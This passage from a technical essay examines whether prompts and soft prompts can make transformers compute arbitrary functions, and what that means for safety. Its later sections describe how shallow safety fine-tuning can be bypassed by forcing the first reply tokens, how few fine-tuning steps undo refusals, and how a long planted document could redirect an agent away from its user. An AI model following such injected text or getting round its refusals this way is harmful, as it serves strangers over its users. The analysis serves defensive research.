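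Suppose the prompt should store the value $y_i$ at the location $x_i$. In the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h$, the exponent for this location is

$$-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2}=\frac{x^\top x_i}{h^2}-\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2}.$$

The last term is the same for every location, so it cancels when attention divides by the total. The other two must match the attention score, or logit, of the prompt vector $p_i$. Because of the appended 1, that score is $x^\top Ap_i+b^\top p_i$, where $A$ contains the first rows of $H$, one for each input coordinate, and $b^\top$ is the row after them. The network's output reads the number $w^\top p_i$ from the prompt vector, where $w$ is a column of the value matrix. The prompt vector therefore has to satisfy

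$$Ap_i=\frac{x_i}{h^2},\qquad b^\top p_i=\beta-\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2},\qquad w^\top p_i=y_i.$$

These are linear equations in the coordinates of $p_i$, and an input with $d$ coordinates gives $d+2$ of them. The rank condition is that the rows of $A$, the row $b^\top$ and the row $w^\top$ are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a linear combination of the others. If it holds, a solution exists for every location and value.

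The logit shift $\beta$ raises the scores of all prompt vectors equally. This leaves their proportions unchanged but multiplies their total weight before normalization by $e^\beta$, so a large $\beta$ makes the content vector's attention to itself negligible.

A network of width 3 with a one-dimensional input is small enough to solve by hand. Let $A=(1,2,0)$, $b=(0,1,1)$ and $w=(1,0,1)$, and suppose that the output should be 2 at $x=1$ and 0 at $x=-1$. With $h=1/2$ and $\beta=3$, the equations for the first location are

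$$p_1+2p_2=4,\qquad p_2+p_3=1,\qquad p_1+p_3=2,$$

and the solution is the prompt vector $(2,1,0)$. The second location gives $(-2,-1,2)$. At $x=0.5$ the kernel estimate is 1.96, but the network returns only 1.50, because the content vector takes almost a third of the attention and contributes its own value of 0.5. Raising $\beta$ to 8 brings the output to 1.96. In exchange, the first prompt vector grows from a length of 2.2 to 4.5 and the second from 3 to 7.6.

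The numbers in $A$, $b$ and $w$ were not special. Hsu and Lai prove that matrices with independent Gaussian entries meet the rank condition with probability one. The condition fails only if certain determinants are exactly zero, which has probability zero when the entries are drawn from a continuous distribution. They extend the result to networks whose input embedding and output readout maps are also random.

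Special weights are therefore not necessary in this setting. The earlier construction suppressed the content with a large negative number in the fixed matrix $H$, whereas the logit shift does this through the prompt. The prompt vectors also need no reserved coordinates to separate locations from values, since one vector can satisfy both kinds of equation at once. A width of $d+2$ is enough, which is 11 for an input with nine coordinates. The construction by Petrov and colleagues needs 27. Their head returns nine numbers instead of one, but the same reasoning with nine value equations would give a width of only 19.

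### The cost in prompt length and vector length

The rate given earlier for this construction, $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d_X)}$ up to logarithmic factors, is for the squared error averaged over random locations, noisy values and random inputs. It depends on the smoothness $\alpha$ and on $d_X$, the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Universality requires a small error at every input, not just on average. The construction should also achieve this if the locations are evenly spaced and the values are exact, because the prompt reproduces the kernel estimate to within the same bound at every input.

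With $\alpha=1$ and $d_X=8$, the error is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many prompt vectors. The typical error is the square root of this measure, and reducing that tenfold takes ten billion times as many. On a two-dimensional surface, the factors are 100 and 10,000.

The prompt vectors also get longer, in proportion to $n^{2/(2\alpha+d_X)}$. A finer approximation needs a smaller bandwidth $h$, so the required scores grow as $1/h^2$, and $\beta$ has to grow with them to keep the content's own attention negligible. For $\alpha=1$ and $d_X=8$, without constants and logarithmic factors, the rates give:

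| Number of prompt vectors | Bandwidth $h$ | Mean squared error, relative to the first row | Length of each vector, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{5}$ | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.10 | 1/10 | 10 |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.03 | 1/100 | 100 |

In eight dimensions, the theorem's error bound includes a factor of $(\log n)^{13}$, so the bound starts to fall only once $n$ exceeds $e^{65}$, or about $10^{28}$. At any prompt length a computer could handle, a longer prompt makes the bound worse. This may be a weakness of the proof, since in experiments on a two-dimensional surface the error fell at roughly the rate the theorem gives without its logarithmic factors.

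A wider network can spread the equations over more coordinates, which makes the vectors shorter. If only the attention and value matrices are random, the part of the length that grows with $n$ shrinks as one over the square root of the width. If the whole network is random, that part shrinks even faster, but the content vector's score with itself grows, which requires a larger $\beta$. In the experiments on such networks, the vectors first became shorter as the width increased, then longer.

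These figures assume weights with a variance of 1. Training usually starts from much smaller weights, with a variance of roughly one over the width. If the attention and value matrices have that variance, the paper's formulas give a bound whose main term grows with the square root of the width, rather than shrinking as the width increases. At a width of 256, this makes the main term 256 times larger. Smaller weights still meet the rank condition, but the prompt vectors need larger norms to produce the same scores.

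Long vectors can also cause rounding errors. With 10,000 prompt vectors on the unit sphere in three dimensions, the theory sets the bandwidth to 0.1 and $\beta$ to at least 150, so the locations nearest to the input get scores of about 200. A location one bandwidth away scores only 0.5 less. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring numbers in this range are 1 apart, so rounding could erase the difference. Some deployed systems avoid this by computing the scores at higher precision.

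### What the experiments found

Hsu and Lai tested their construction on that sphere, with a smooth target function, noisy values and networks of width 256. The constructed prompts did about as well as the kernel estimator they imitate. When only the attention and value matrices were random, prompts found by gradient descent improved slightly faster than the constructed ones as they got longer, so the construction is probably not the most efficient. Training the weights without a prompt achieved almost nothing, because a head that sees a single token can only compute a linear function of it, plus a constant.

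In the fully random networks, gradient descent on the prompt learned nothing useful, although the constructed prompts still worked. The researchers attribute this to the very large scores that such weights produce, which gradient methods cannot handle. The search failed even though a good prompt existed, so negative results from prompt training on real models should be interpreted with care.

All of these networks had random weights or weights trained for the one test function, so the experiments do not show whether training on text makes a network easier or harder to steer. Training is unlikely to make the rows in the rank condition exactly dependent, but it could make them nearly dependent, and the required prompt vectors would then have very large norms.

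### From one content token to two

The theorem covers a single content token, and the same network cannot do as well with two. Let $x$ be the last token, where the network gives its answer, and let $z$ be the token before it. The weights alone determine the score $s(z)$ that $x$ gives to $z$ and the value $v(z)$ that it takes from it. The output is

$$\frac{a+e^{s(z)}v(z)}{b+e^{s(z)}}.$$

The prompt and the attention from $x$ to itself determine only $a$ and $b$ (here $b$ is a number, not the row $b^\top$ above). Both may depend on $x$, but neither depends on $z$. For a given last token, a prompt of any length therefore adjusts only two numbers.

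Requiring the output to be $y$ at a particular $z$ gives the equation $a-yb=e^{s(z)}(y-v(z))$, which is linear in $a$ and $b$. Two such requirements usually fix $a$ and $b$, which then determine the output at any third value of $z$. For example, if $s(z)=0$ and $v(z)=z$, the output is $(a+z)/(b+1)$. This is a straight line in $z$, so no prompt can make the output equal 0, 1 and 0 when $z$ is 0, 1 and 2.

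This holds for all weights, whether random, trained or constructed, so a layer of this kind is never universal for two content tokens. It is consistent with the two examples that Wang and colleagues proved impossible for certain single layers, where the shared token corresponds to $x$. A result that covers real inputs must therefore use what comes after the first attention layer, as the sequence construction by Petrov and colleagues does.

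Hsu and Lai leave open whether their theorem extends to deeper random networks with several heads, MLPs, residual connections and normalisation. When the weights can be chosen freely, extra components usually only add to what a network can express. They may not help when the weights are random and only the prompt can change, because each additional layer also transforms the prompt's effect on the previous layer's output.

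### Memorising data with untrained networks

Some evidence comes from full transformers. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports that soft prompts made randomly initialised transformers memorise finite datasets. Unlike the coin-toss predictions of untrained networks, memorisation cannot be achieved with a constant answer. Wang and Lin also found that initialisation affects the result and that data with simpler (low-rank) structure need shorter prompts. Memorising a finite dataset falls short of universality, which also requires the right output between the data points.

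Wang and Lin also prove that a transformer of constant size can memorise $n$ input–output pairs with a prompt of about $\sqrt{nN}$ vectors, where $N$ is the length of the sequences. With sequences of 100 tokens, 10,000 pairs need about 1,000 vectors (ten pairs per vector), and a million pairs need about 10,000 vectors (100 pairs per vector).

This looks incompatible with *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, which shows that the number of memorised items grows at most linearly with prompt length. The two theorems must rest on different assumptions, likely including different ones about numerical precision. If the answers are unrelated, each pair adds at least a fixed amount of information. A vector of fixed width and precision can hold only a limited amount, so the number of pairs per vector cannot keep growing on a real computer. Wang and Lin also describe a trade-off between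 prompt length and the number of steps the model takes to generate its answer, which may be another difference.

### Whether gradient descent produces such a head

Results on random weights show that steerable heads need not be rare, but a deployed model's weights come from gradient descent. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can produce a head that looks up the nearest example, which is close to what the universality proof requires.

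In their training task, the prompt lists $N$ random points on a sphere, each with a random label of +1 or −1. A query point follows, and the correct answer is the label of the listed point nearest to it. The labels are new in every prompt, so the head cannot memorise them and has to learn to look up the nearest point's label. Each vector contains a point's coordinates, its label and a flag that is 1 for the query and 0 for the listed points.

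Training reduces to adjusting two numbers in the attention matrix. One is a factor $\xi$ that multiplies the dot product between the query and each listed point, so it has the same role as the sharpness $\lambda$. The other acts on the flag and keeps the query from attending to itself. Suppose one listed point is 30° from the query with label +1, and another is 60° away with label −1. If the query doesn't attend to itself, the output is $\tanh(0.183\,\xi)$, which is 0.18 at $\xi=1$, 0.95 at $\xi=10$ and 0.999 at $\xi=20$, so the head approaches the correct answer of +1 as $\xi$ grows. Li and colleagues prove that the training error goes to zero even though the loss has an irregular shape that could trap gradient descent. The trained head also stays close to the nearest-neighbour rule for other distributions of points on the sphere, as long as points with the wrong label are rarely almost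 as close to the query as the nearest point.

A short calculation shows that the trained head meets the rank condition of Hsu and Lai. For points with $d$ coordinates, its width is $d+2$, the smallest their construction allows. A prompt vector's first $d$ coordinates can match $x_i/h^2$, its flag can supply the constant, and its label can supply the value. The equations can all be solved if $\xi$ and the flag's weight are both nonzero. Training starts at $\xi=0$, where no prompt can make the output depend on the query, but then moves $\xi$ away from zero. Someone who supplies soft prompts could therefore make the trained head approximate any continuous scalar-valued function on the sphere, although it was trained to do only one kind of lookup.

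This proves that training can lead to universality for single tokens, but the conditions were favourable. Li and colleagues froze a value matrix that already read out the labels, and they chose starting weights that already suppressed the query's attention to itself. They leave training from random weights to future work. The task also required only lookup. Some lookup also helps in predicting ordinary text. For instance, when a rare name recurs, the word that followed it the first time is a good guess for the next word. But a head that has learned to find names may read only the few directions that distinguish names, which would limit the functions a prompt can make it compute.

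### Measurements that would help to decide the question

One could test the rank condition using only a model's weights and a sample of text. For each head, one would find the directions in which its inputs vary, add a direction in which they are constant, and form the matrix of score and value equations. The smallest singular value of this matrix is more informative than its rank, because rounding errors give almost any matrix full rank. This value measures how close the equations are to being dependent, and the bound on the length of the prompt vectors is inversely proportional to it. If it is 0.001, the vectors may have to be a thousand times as long as if it were 1.

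One could then compare the required length with the length that the model's normalisation allows. If the required vectors are short enough, what the proof requires of the head is realistic. If they are far too long, this construction fails for soft prompts, though another might still work. In LLaMA-7B, the full condition must fail if a head's inputs vary in 128 or more independent directions, because the head reads only 128 directions and one is needed for the constant. The test would therefore have to measure how many of the input directions a prompt can use, and how many matter for telling tokens apart.

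A second test should look at the model's final output, because a prefix that controls one head may not control the answer. The test would randomly assign one of two replies to each of $k$ different input tokens, then train a prefix of $N$ vectors to produce these replies. With 20 tokens there are about a million assignments, and it is implausible that a model has learned all of them as separate skills. The test would measure the largest $k$ that a prefix of a given length can handle. If this maximum keeps growing with $N$, prefixes can install arbitrary rules for single tokens. If it soon levels off, that favours the view that prefixes mainly select among existing skills. The same test with pairs of tokens, where the correct reply depends on both, would show whether the limits on a single layer still matter in a deep model.

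A failure in this test could come from the search, as it did in Hsu and Lai's fully random networks. One control that can help is to draw a prefix at random, record the model's replies with it, and then run the search for a prefix that reproduces them. At least one such prefix exists by design. If the search succeeds on these planted rules but fails on equally long random ones, the random rules probably have no prefix of the length searched, although prefixes for the planted rules might be easier to find. If it fails on both, we can't conclude anything about the model from this test.

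Running the same tests on an untrained copy of the model would separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. If the untrained copy can learn more random rules from a prefix than the trained model, training has reduced what a prompt can do, and theorems about random weights overstate the risk. If the trained model learns more, those theorems may understate it.

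## Whether results about vectors carry over to ordinary text

The theorems about steerable heads, and the tests that would look for such heads, assume that someone can insert freely chosen vectors into the model. Most people who use a deployed model can only send it text. For them, even a model with ideal attention and value matrices would be universal only if text could have the same effect as those vectors. Petrov and colleagues argue briefly, near the end of their paper, that text could have this effect.

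### From prefix vectors to tokens

Their argument has two steps. The first turns a prefix into a soft prompt by lining up all the prefix vectors at the first layer, in one block for each layer. If a function of $T$ content tokens needs $N$ prefix vectors per layer, the soft prompt needs $O(TN)$ vectors, because their sequence construction has $T+2$ layers.

For this to work, the block for the fifth layer has to pass through the first four layers intact, and the fifth layer has to attend to that block and ignore the others. Petrov and colleagues say that this takes "an appropriate attention mechanism and position embeddings". There is no reason to expect a trained model to have them. Its layers change the vectors at every position, so a vector meant for the fifth layer would probably be altered before reaching it.

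The second step spells out each soft vector in hard tokens by treating the tokens as digits. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector (0.37, 0.82) becomes the sequence 3, 7, 8, 2. A larger vocabulary stores more in each token, so a coordinate with precision $\epsilon$ takes about $\log_V(1/\epsilon)$ tokens, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The whole prompt then has

$$O\!\left(\log_V(\epsilon^{-1})\,m\,T\,N\right)$$

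tokens, where $m$ is the dimension of the sphere on which the content vectors lie. The model needs extra layers to reverse the encoding. In the example, they would have to divide the first digit by 10 and the second by 100, add the results and put the sum in the right coordinate.

Suppose $T=10$, $m=8$ and $N=1{,}000$. Twelve layers with 1,000 vectors each give 12,000 soft vectors. Each vector contains 18 numbers, nine for the control point and nine for the value stored there, so at one token per number the prompt has 216,000 tokens. That is long, but the conversion multiplies $N$ by only 216, which is far smaller than the known bound on $N$.

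Vectors in real models are much wider. One in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per coordinate. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so specifying one arbitrary vector takes about 4,400 tokens, more than twice as many as fit in the model's context window. A useful vector may need far less precision, but LLaMA-7B still has no layers designed to decode a vector from tokens. Its tokens stand for pieces of words, and training determined how the model combines them.

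Both steps therefore require particular weights, in addition to those the original theorem requires. Petrov and colleagues say only that their results "may translate to prompting".

### How many behaviours a text prompt can select

By the same counting as before, $k$ tokens can select at most $V^k$ behaviours of a model that always chooses the most probable next token, whatever its weights. Selecting an arbitrary rule for one-token questions therefore takes a prompt of at least $V$ tokens. For two-token questions it takes at least $V^2$ tokens, because there are $V^2$ such questions and hence $V^{V^2}$ rules for answering them. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about a billion tokens, and three-token questions require about 33 trillion. No text prompt of practical length can select an arbitrary rule even for two-token questions, so a model with a text interface cannot be made to do literally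 anything.

However, we can't tell by counting which rules are out of reach. Nearly all of them are random tables that nobody would want, while a few words can describe a rule like "repeat the second token". Counting has the same limitation for individual answers. Yu and colleagues prove that if prompts are much shorter than the desired answer, no prompt can produce some of the possible answers, because there are fewer prompts than answers. If the prompt is five tokens shorter than the answer, prompts can produce at most about one in $3\times10^{22}$ of the possible answers. But nearly all possible answers are gibberish, and a harmful text could easily be among the few that a prompt can produce.

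The small number of short prompts also makes their effects more predictable. Yu and colleagues derive a bound on how many sample requests are needed to estimate how well prompts will work on new requests of the same kind. For prompts of up to 20 tokens, 176,000 examples are enough to estimate every prompt's success rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. This holds even for a prompt chosen because it did best on the sample. Longer prompts need proportionally more examples.

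### One transformer that runs any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoid the conversion from vectors in *Ask, and it shall be given* by designing a transformer for text from the start. They prove that one transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given the right text prompt for each. Each function's prompt is finite and stays the same for all inputs, which can be of any length. A function is computable if some program can calculate it. The formal definition uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A system that can compute everything a Turing machine can is called Turing-complete.

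In this construction the prompt is a program. It controls two tapes, A and B, whose cells contain 0 or 1, and it can move along a tape, write to a cell, jump to another instruction depending on what a cell contains, and halt. A vocabulary of 23 tokens is enough for all programs. Each input bit takes up two cells, 10 for a 0 and 11 for a 1, so that the machine can tell an input of 0 from blank tape. A program that reverses a single bit needs six instructions:

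| Number | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Move one cell right on tape A |
| 1 | If this cell of tape A contains 1, go to instruction 4 |
| 2 | Write 1 on tape A |
| 3 | Halt |
| 4 | Write 0 on tape A |
| 5 | Halt |

If the input is 1, tape A starts with 11. The program moves to the second cell, finds a 1, jumps to instruction 4, writes 0 and halts. The tape now contains 10, which is the code for 0. Written as a prompt, the program has 12 tokens, including one at each end to mark its start and end. The jump takes five of them because its distance is written as three plus signs. A separate token for every possible distance would make the vocabulary infinite.

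The transformer has nowhere to store the tapes, so it writes down each step as it carries it out. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. For the input 1, recording the steps takes eight tokens, and the answer follows between two markers.

The transformer retrieves a cell's contents by searching this record for steps at which the machine was at that cell. The machine's position is the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left. Attention can only compute averages, so after $i$ tokens it gives the position divided by $i$. The construction pairs this number with $1/i$ and uses layer normalisation to rescale the pair to length 1, which removes the factor $1/i$. Steps at the same cell then have identical vectors, whose dot product is 1, and steps at different cells have vectors with a smaller dot product.

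The chain of thought is essential. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Hahn that transformers without one cannot even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. With a chain of thought, the number of tokens the model must generate grows only in proportion to the program's running time on a two-tape Turing machine. Programs for machines with more tapes require more tokens by a logarithmic factor.

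The proof relies on two idealisations. First, it replaces softmax with hardmax, which gives all the attention to the position with the highest score, however small its lead. Softmax always spreads its attention out in a long enough text. Petrov warns in his thesis that hardmax may look like a negligible technical assumption but gives models with substantially different properties. Second, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, or at least precision that increases with the length of the text. For a total of $I$ tokens, the scores that the model must tell apart can differ by as little as the order of $I^{-5}$, so every doubling of the length requires about five more bits. At a million tokens this comes to around 100 bits, apart from a constant, while a 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits.

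A trained model doesn't have the weights that Qiu and colleagues constructed, but it could partly achieve the same result by following plain-language instructions and writing down each step. How far it gets depends on its reliability. If it performs each step correctly with probability 0.999, it completes 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time. With probability 0.99999, that rises to 99%.

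Turing-completeness adds little to the risk that a model will disclose harmful information. Any laptop can run the same programs, and a program that prints dangerous instructions must contain them or a method of working them out. Whoever writes the program has to supply that knowledge, as does the writer of a prefix.

### What text prompts cannot do with softmax

Yu and colleagues keep softmax and reach less favourable conclusions about text prompts. They call a prompt short if it has at most $cL^d$ tokens with $d<1$, where $L$ is the length of the answer, and long if it has more than $cL^d$ tokens with $d>1$.

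A short prompt has little effect on the average loss per token of a long answer, because its share of the attention shrinks as the model writes more text. For a long enough answer, the effect is smaller than any amount chosen in advance. A model that is bad at some long task therefore remains about as bad at it with a short prompt.

When the prompt is long, the question gets too little attention. Suppose two questions have the same length and end in the same token, and an answer is longer than either. If a long enough prompt makes the model give that answer to one question, the same prompt makes the model give that answer to the other with almost the same probability. Yu and colleagues call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon".

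How long the prompt has to be depends on the model. Suppose that a head reads $n$ prompt tokens and one question token, whose score exceeds theirs by $s$. The question token's share of the attention is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n}.$$

With $s=10$, this falls to a half at about 22,000 prompt tokens and to 2% at a million. With $s=20$, it is still 99.8% at a million. If some heads attend to the question strongly enough, the effect may never appear at the prompt lengths people use.

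Yu and colleagues tested prompts of different lengths on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium one was a hint condensed from the problem's own solution, about a tenth as long as the answer. The long one combined the hints for all 90 problems. The models solved this many problems at the first attempt:

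| Model | No prompt | Short prompt | Hint for the problem | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The short prompt did not raise any of the scores, but it tended to delay the first mistake. The long prompt did worse than the single hint because the models sometimes used an approach meant for another problem. The same 90 hints preceded every problem, yet the models still solved between 30 and 77 of the problems, so the long prompt did not force the same answer on every question. The medium prompt contained the main idea of the solution and nothing irrelevant, which explains its advantage more simply than its length does.

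Yu and colleagues prove that some transformers, though not necessarily all, avoid both problems when the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's.

### How this fits with Turing-completeness

Yu and colleagues prove that no transformer has a suitable hard prompt for every possible set of answers to certain questions. The proof helps to explain why this incompleteness theorem doesn't contradict the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, although it seems to.

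The proof uses two questions of equal length. The desired answers begin with the same long text $y$ and differ only in their last token. The counting argument lets us choose a $y$ that no short prompt makes the model write, so the prompt must be long too. When the model reaches the last token, the question sits between a long prompt and a long $y$ and receives hardly any attention. The model's predictions are therefore almost the same for both questions, and it cannot give both desired tokens a probability above 55%. The argument does not depend on the polynomial limit on prompt length, so it seems to exclude longer prompts too.

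The transformer of Qiu and colleagues could handle this task with a program that writes $y$, checks the question and adds the right token. Yu and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that Qiu's transformer is specially constructed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues' theorem covers every transformer of the type they define, however it is constructed.

The definition of a transformer matters more. Yu and colleagues use softmax attention with bounded scores, so a single token's influence shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. Qiu and colleagues use hardmax, which can pick out one token among any number. They also extract the answer from a longer chain of thought, whereas Yu and colleagues require the model to answer immediately.

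Deployed models use softmax, as in the negative result, but they can also write out intermediate steps, as in the positive one. They also have a maximum text length, whereas the negative result depends on texts that can grow without limit. Within that maximum, a softmax head behaves almost like hardmax if its top score is far enough above the others. The incompleteness theorem therefore doesn't identify any task that a particular deployed model cannot be prompted to do.

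### What the limits are worth for safety

None of these limits offers much protection against a person who wants one harmful output. The NP-completeness result is about the worst case, and its proof builds a new transformer for each logic problem, so it does not show that a harmful output is hard to get from a particular model.

The vocabulary of that transformer has one token for every variable in the logic problem and one for every clause (a condition that the variables must satisfy). The prompt makes a variable true by repeating its token many times and false by leaving it out. The attention layer measures how often each token occurs. The desired answer lists the clauses in order, and the model is likely to write it only if the prompt satisfies every clause. A problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a vocabulary of 500 tokens and vectors with 2,000 coordinates.

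The search becomes hard as the logic problems grow, and the transformers grow with them, so this doesn't tell us how hard it is to find a prompt for one existing model. Yu and colleagues also say that their result about optimal prompts does not extend to the local optima that practical search methods find. Someone who wants a harmful answer can use any prompt that produces one, even if it isn't optimal.

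The limit on short prompts applies to the average loss per token, which can change little even when a whole answer becomes far more likely. Suppose a harmful answer has 1,000 tokens, and a model would give each of the first five a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.9. If a short prompt raises the first five to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the average loss per token falls only from 0.139 to 0.105, but the whole answer becomes about $6\times10^{14}$ times as likely. If a model's refusal depends mainly on how its reply begins, a short prompt could overcome it without contradicting the theorem.

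A very long prompt that dictates the answer can still be dangerous. If the harm lies in information, the writer of the prompt probably had that information already, since Yu and colleagues suggest that such a prompt usually contains it. But an agent may read a stranger's long document before it carries out its user's request. If the document influences the agent more than the request does, the agent does what the stranger wants. This is worse because it would do the same for every user.

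The incompleteness theorem shows that no single model can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers, but someone with a harmful purpose usually needs only one set, and may need only one answer.

### Which outputs short prompts reach in real models

Theory does not settle which outputs prompts can reach in trained models. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava et al., 2023) studies this question using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by its inputs. According to Yu and colleagues, it examines whether prompts of at most $k$ tokens can push a model's output distribution closer to a chosen target. Unlike universality, this question concerns a given model and prompts with a fixed maximum length.

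Petrov reports a comparison of hard and soft prompts on LLaMA-7B that counted how many different texts the model writes when the prompt is a single token or vector and no question follows. Single hard tokens produced fewer than 32,000 different completions, the maximum possible with one token, while a partial search over one soft vector found more than that. Still, there are about $10^{45}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, so both kinds of prompt reached only a tiny fraction of them.

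These counts show that vectors can produce more outputs than tokens do in a trained model, not only in constructed ones. They don't show whether a prompt can control how the model replies to questions or make it produce a particular text. For safety, it would be more useful to list outputs that a model should never produce and record the length of the shortest prompt found for each. LLaMA-7B also dates from 2023 and has no safety fine-tuning, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

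### Which users can supply which prompts

How closely a user can approach the setting of the universality theorems depends on what the model's operator lets them send:

| Access | What the user chooses | Strongest type of prompt | Relation to the theorems about vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Tokens | Hard prompt | Most distant, because the model would have to decode tokens into vectors |
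| Image or audio input | Pixel or sound values, which an encoder turns into vectors | Between a hard prompt and a soft prompt | Closer, but limited to vectors that the encoder can produce |
| Service that accepts vectors | Vectors at the first layer or at every layer | Soft prompt or prefix | The same setting, if the weights are suitable |
| Open weights | All inputs and the weights themselves | Prefix | The same setting, but the user can also retrain the model |

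Image and audio inputs are the least clear case. In many models that accept images, a separate network called an encoder turns the image into vectors, which the language model reads alongside the text vectors. Pixel values come in small steps, so the image vectors can vary almost continuously, while the vectors of text tokens come from a fixed list.

An image can also carry much more information than a short text. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At eight bits each, they contain as many bits as about 80,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. This is an upper limit, because the encoder discards much of the detail.

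Continuous inputs thus come closer to what the theorems assume, but users still can't choose the vectors freely. The encoder's weights are fixed too, and it may be unable to produce the vectors a construction needs, for instance because they are too long. Researchers therefore have to check separately for each encoder whether an image can replace a given soft prompt.

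## What the limits mean for safety fine-tuning and for removing knowledge in training

A developer can use training in two ways to prevent an undesirable output. Suppression trains the model not to show an ability that stays in its weights. Removal takes the ability out of the weights or keeps the model from acquiring it. If prompts only elicit what a model has learned, removal should protect better, because a prompt may undo suppression but can't elicit an ability the model lacks. If the model is universal, neither method guarantees that the output is prevented, since both produce another fixed transformer.

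The two positions disagree less than this suggests. Even in the universality constructions, a prompt that restores removed knowledge has to contain that knowledge. Anyone who believes that prompts only elicit can accept this too, because models learn in training how to read a passage and answer questions about it. The real disagreement is about models that lack the skill to use what the prompt supplies:

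| Measure | If prompts only elicit | If the model is universal |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | A prompt may bring the ability back | Some prompt brings it back |
| Removal | A prompt must supply what is missing, and the model must already know how to use it | Some prompt works, but it must supply what is missing |

### How far into a reply safety fine-tuning reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model's replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Since a base model already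 tends to continue such an opening with a refusal, safety fine-tuning could achieve most of its effect just by making these openings likely.

To test this, the researchers measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. They attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning scores only replies that the model produces, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

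A low probability for a whole answer can therefore be misleading. Suppose training makes a harmful answer of 100 tokens $10^{15}$ times less likely. It could do this shallowly, by dividing the probability of each of the first five tokens by 1,000, or deeply, by dividing the probability of every token by about 1.41. If something gets the model past the first five tokens, the shallow change has no further effect, but the deep change still makes the rest of the answer almost $2\times10^{14}$ times less likely than before training. The shallow case resembles the earlier toy model whose texts are either rude throughout or polite throughout, where a few rude sentences in the prompt were enough to make the model continue rudely.

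Qi and colleagues tried to make safety training affect more of the model's answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came immediately half of the time, and otherwise after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on its own earlier replies to ordinary requests, to keep it useful. Afterwards, its predictions differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers than before. The success rates of the attacks they tested fell from 37–84% to 1–19%. The model became only slightly less useful, with judges preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

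*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with its staged training method, compared with 3.3 with standard direct preference optimisation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models can detect harmful content deep into a reply even when they keep writing it. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply, the internal vectors at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, while those at the generated words separated them poorly.

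Shallow refusals are also easy to train away. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. As a countermeasure they changed the fine-tuning objective so that the early tokens resist change. The training signal at position $t$ is multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}},\qquad \Delta_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{new}}},$$

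where the two probabilities are those that the original and the newly trained model give to the token in the training example. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token more likely than the original did. If the token has become $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely, the weight is 0.04 with $\beta_t=2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.90 with $\beta_t=0.1$, the value used after them. In a test with harmful training data, this kept harmful replies at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on harmless mathematics problems, the constrained model solved 37.4% of them and the unconstrained one 41.7%. The constraint helps a company that fine-tunes models on behalf of customers. It does nothing against people who have the weights, since they can choose their own objective.

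### A small change to the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of shortcut in the weights. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on. Only the combination determines whether an input is safe, as with "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb". Safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a single empty token.

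The researchers then compared an MLP weight matrix $W$ before safety fine-tuning with the matrix $W+\Delta W$ after it. In the simplest case, the change has the form $\Delta W=s\,uv^\top$, so that for an input vector $a$ the layer computes

$$(W+\Delta W)a=Wa+s\,(v^\top a)\,u.$$

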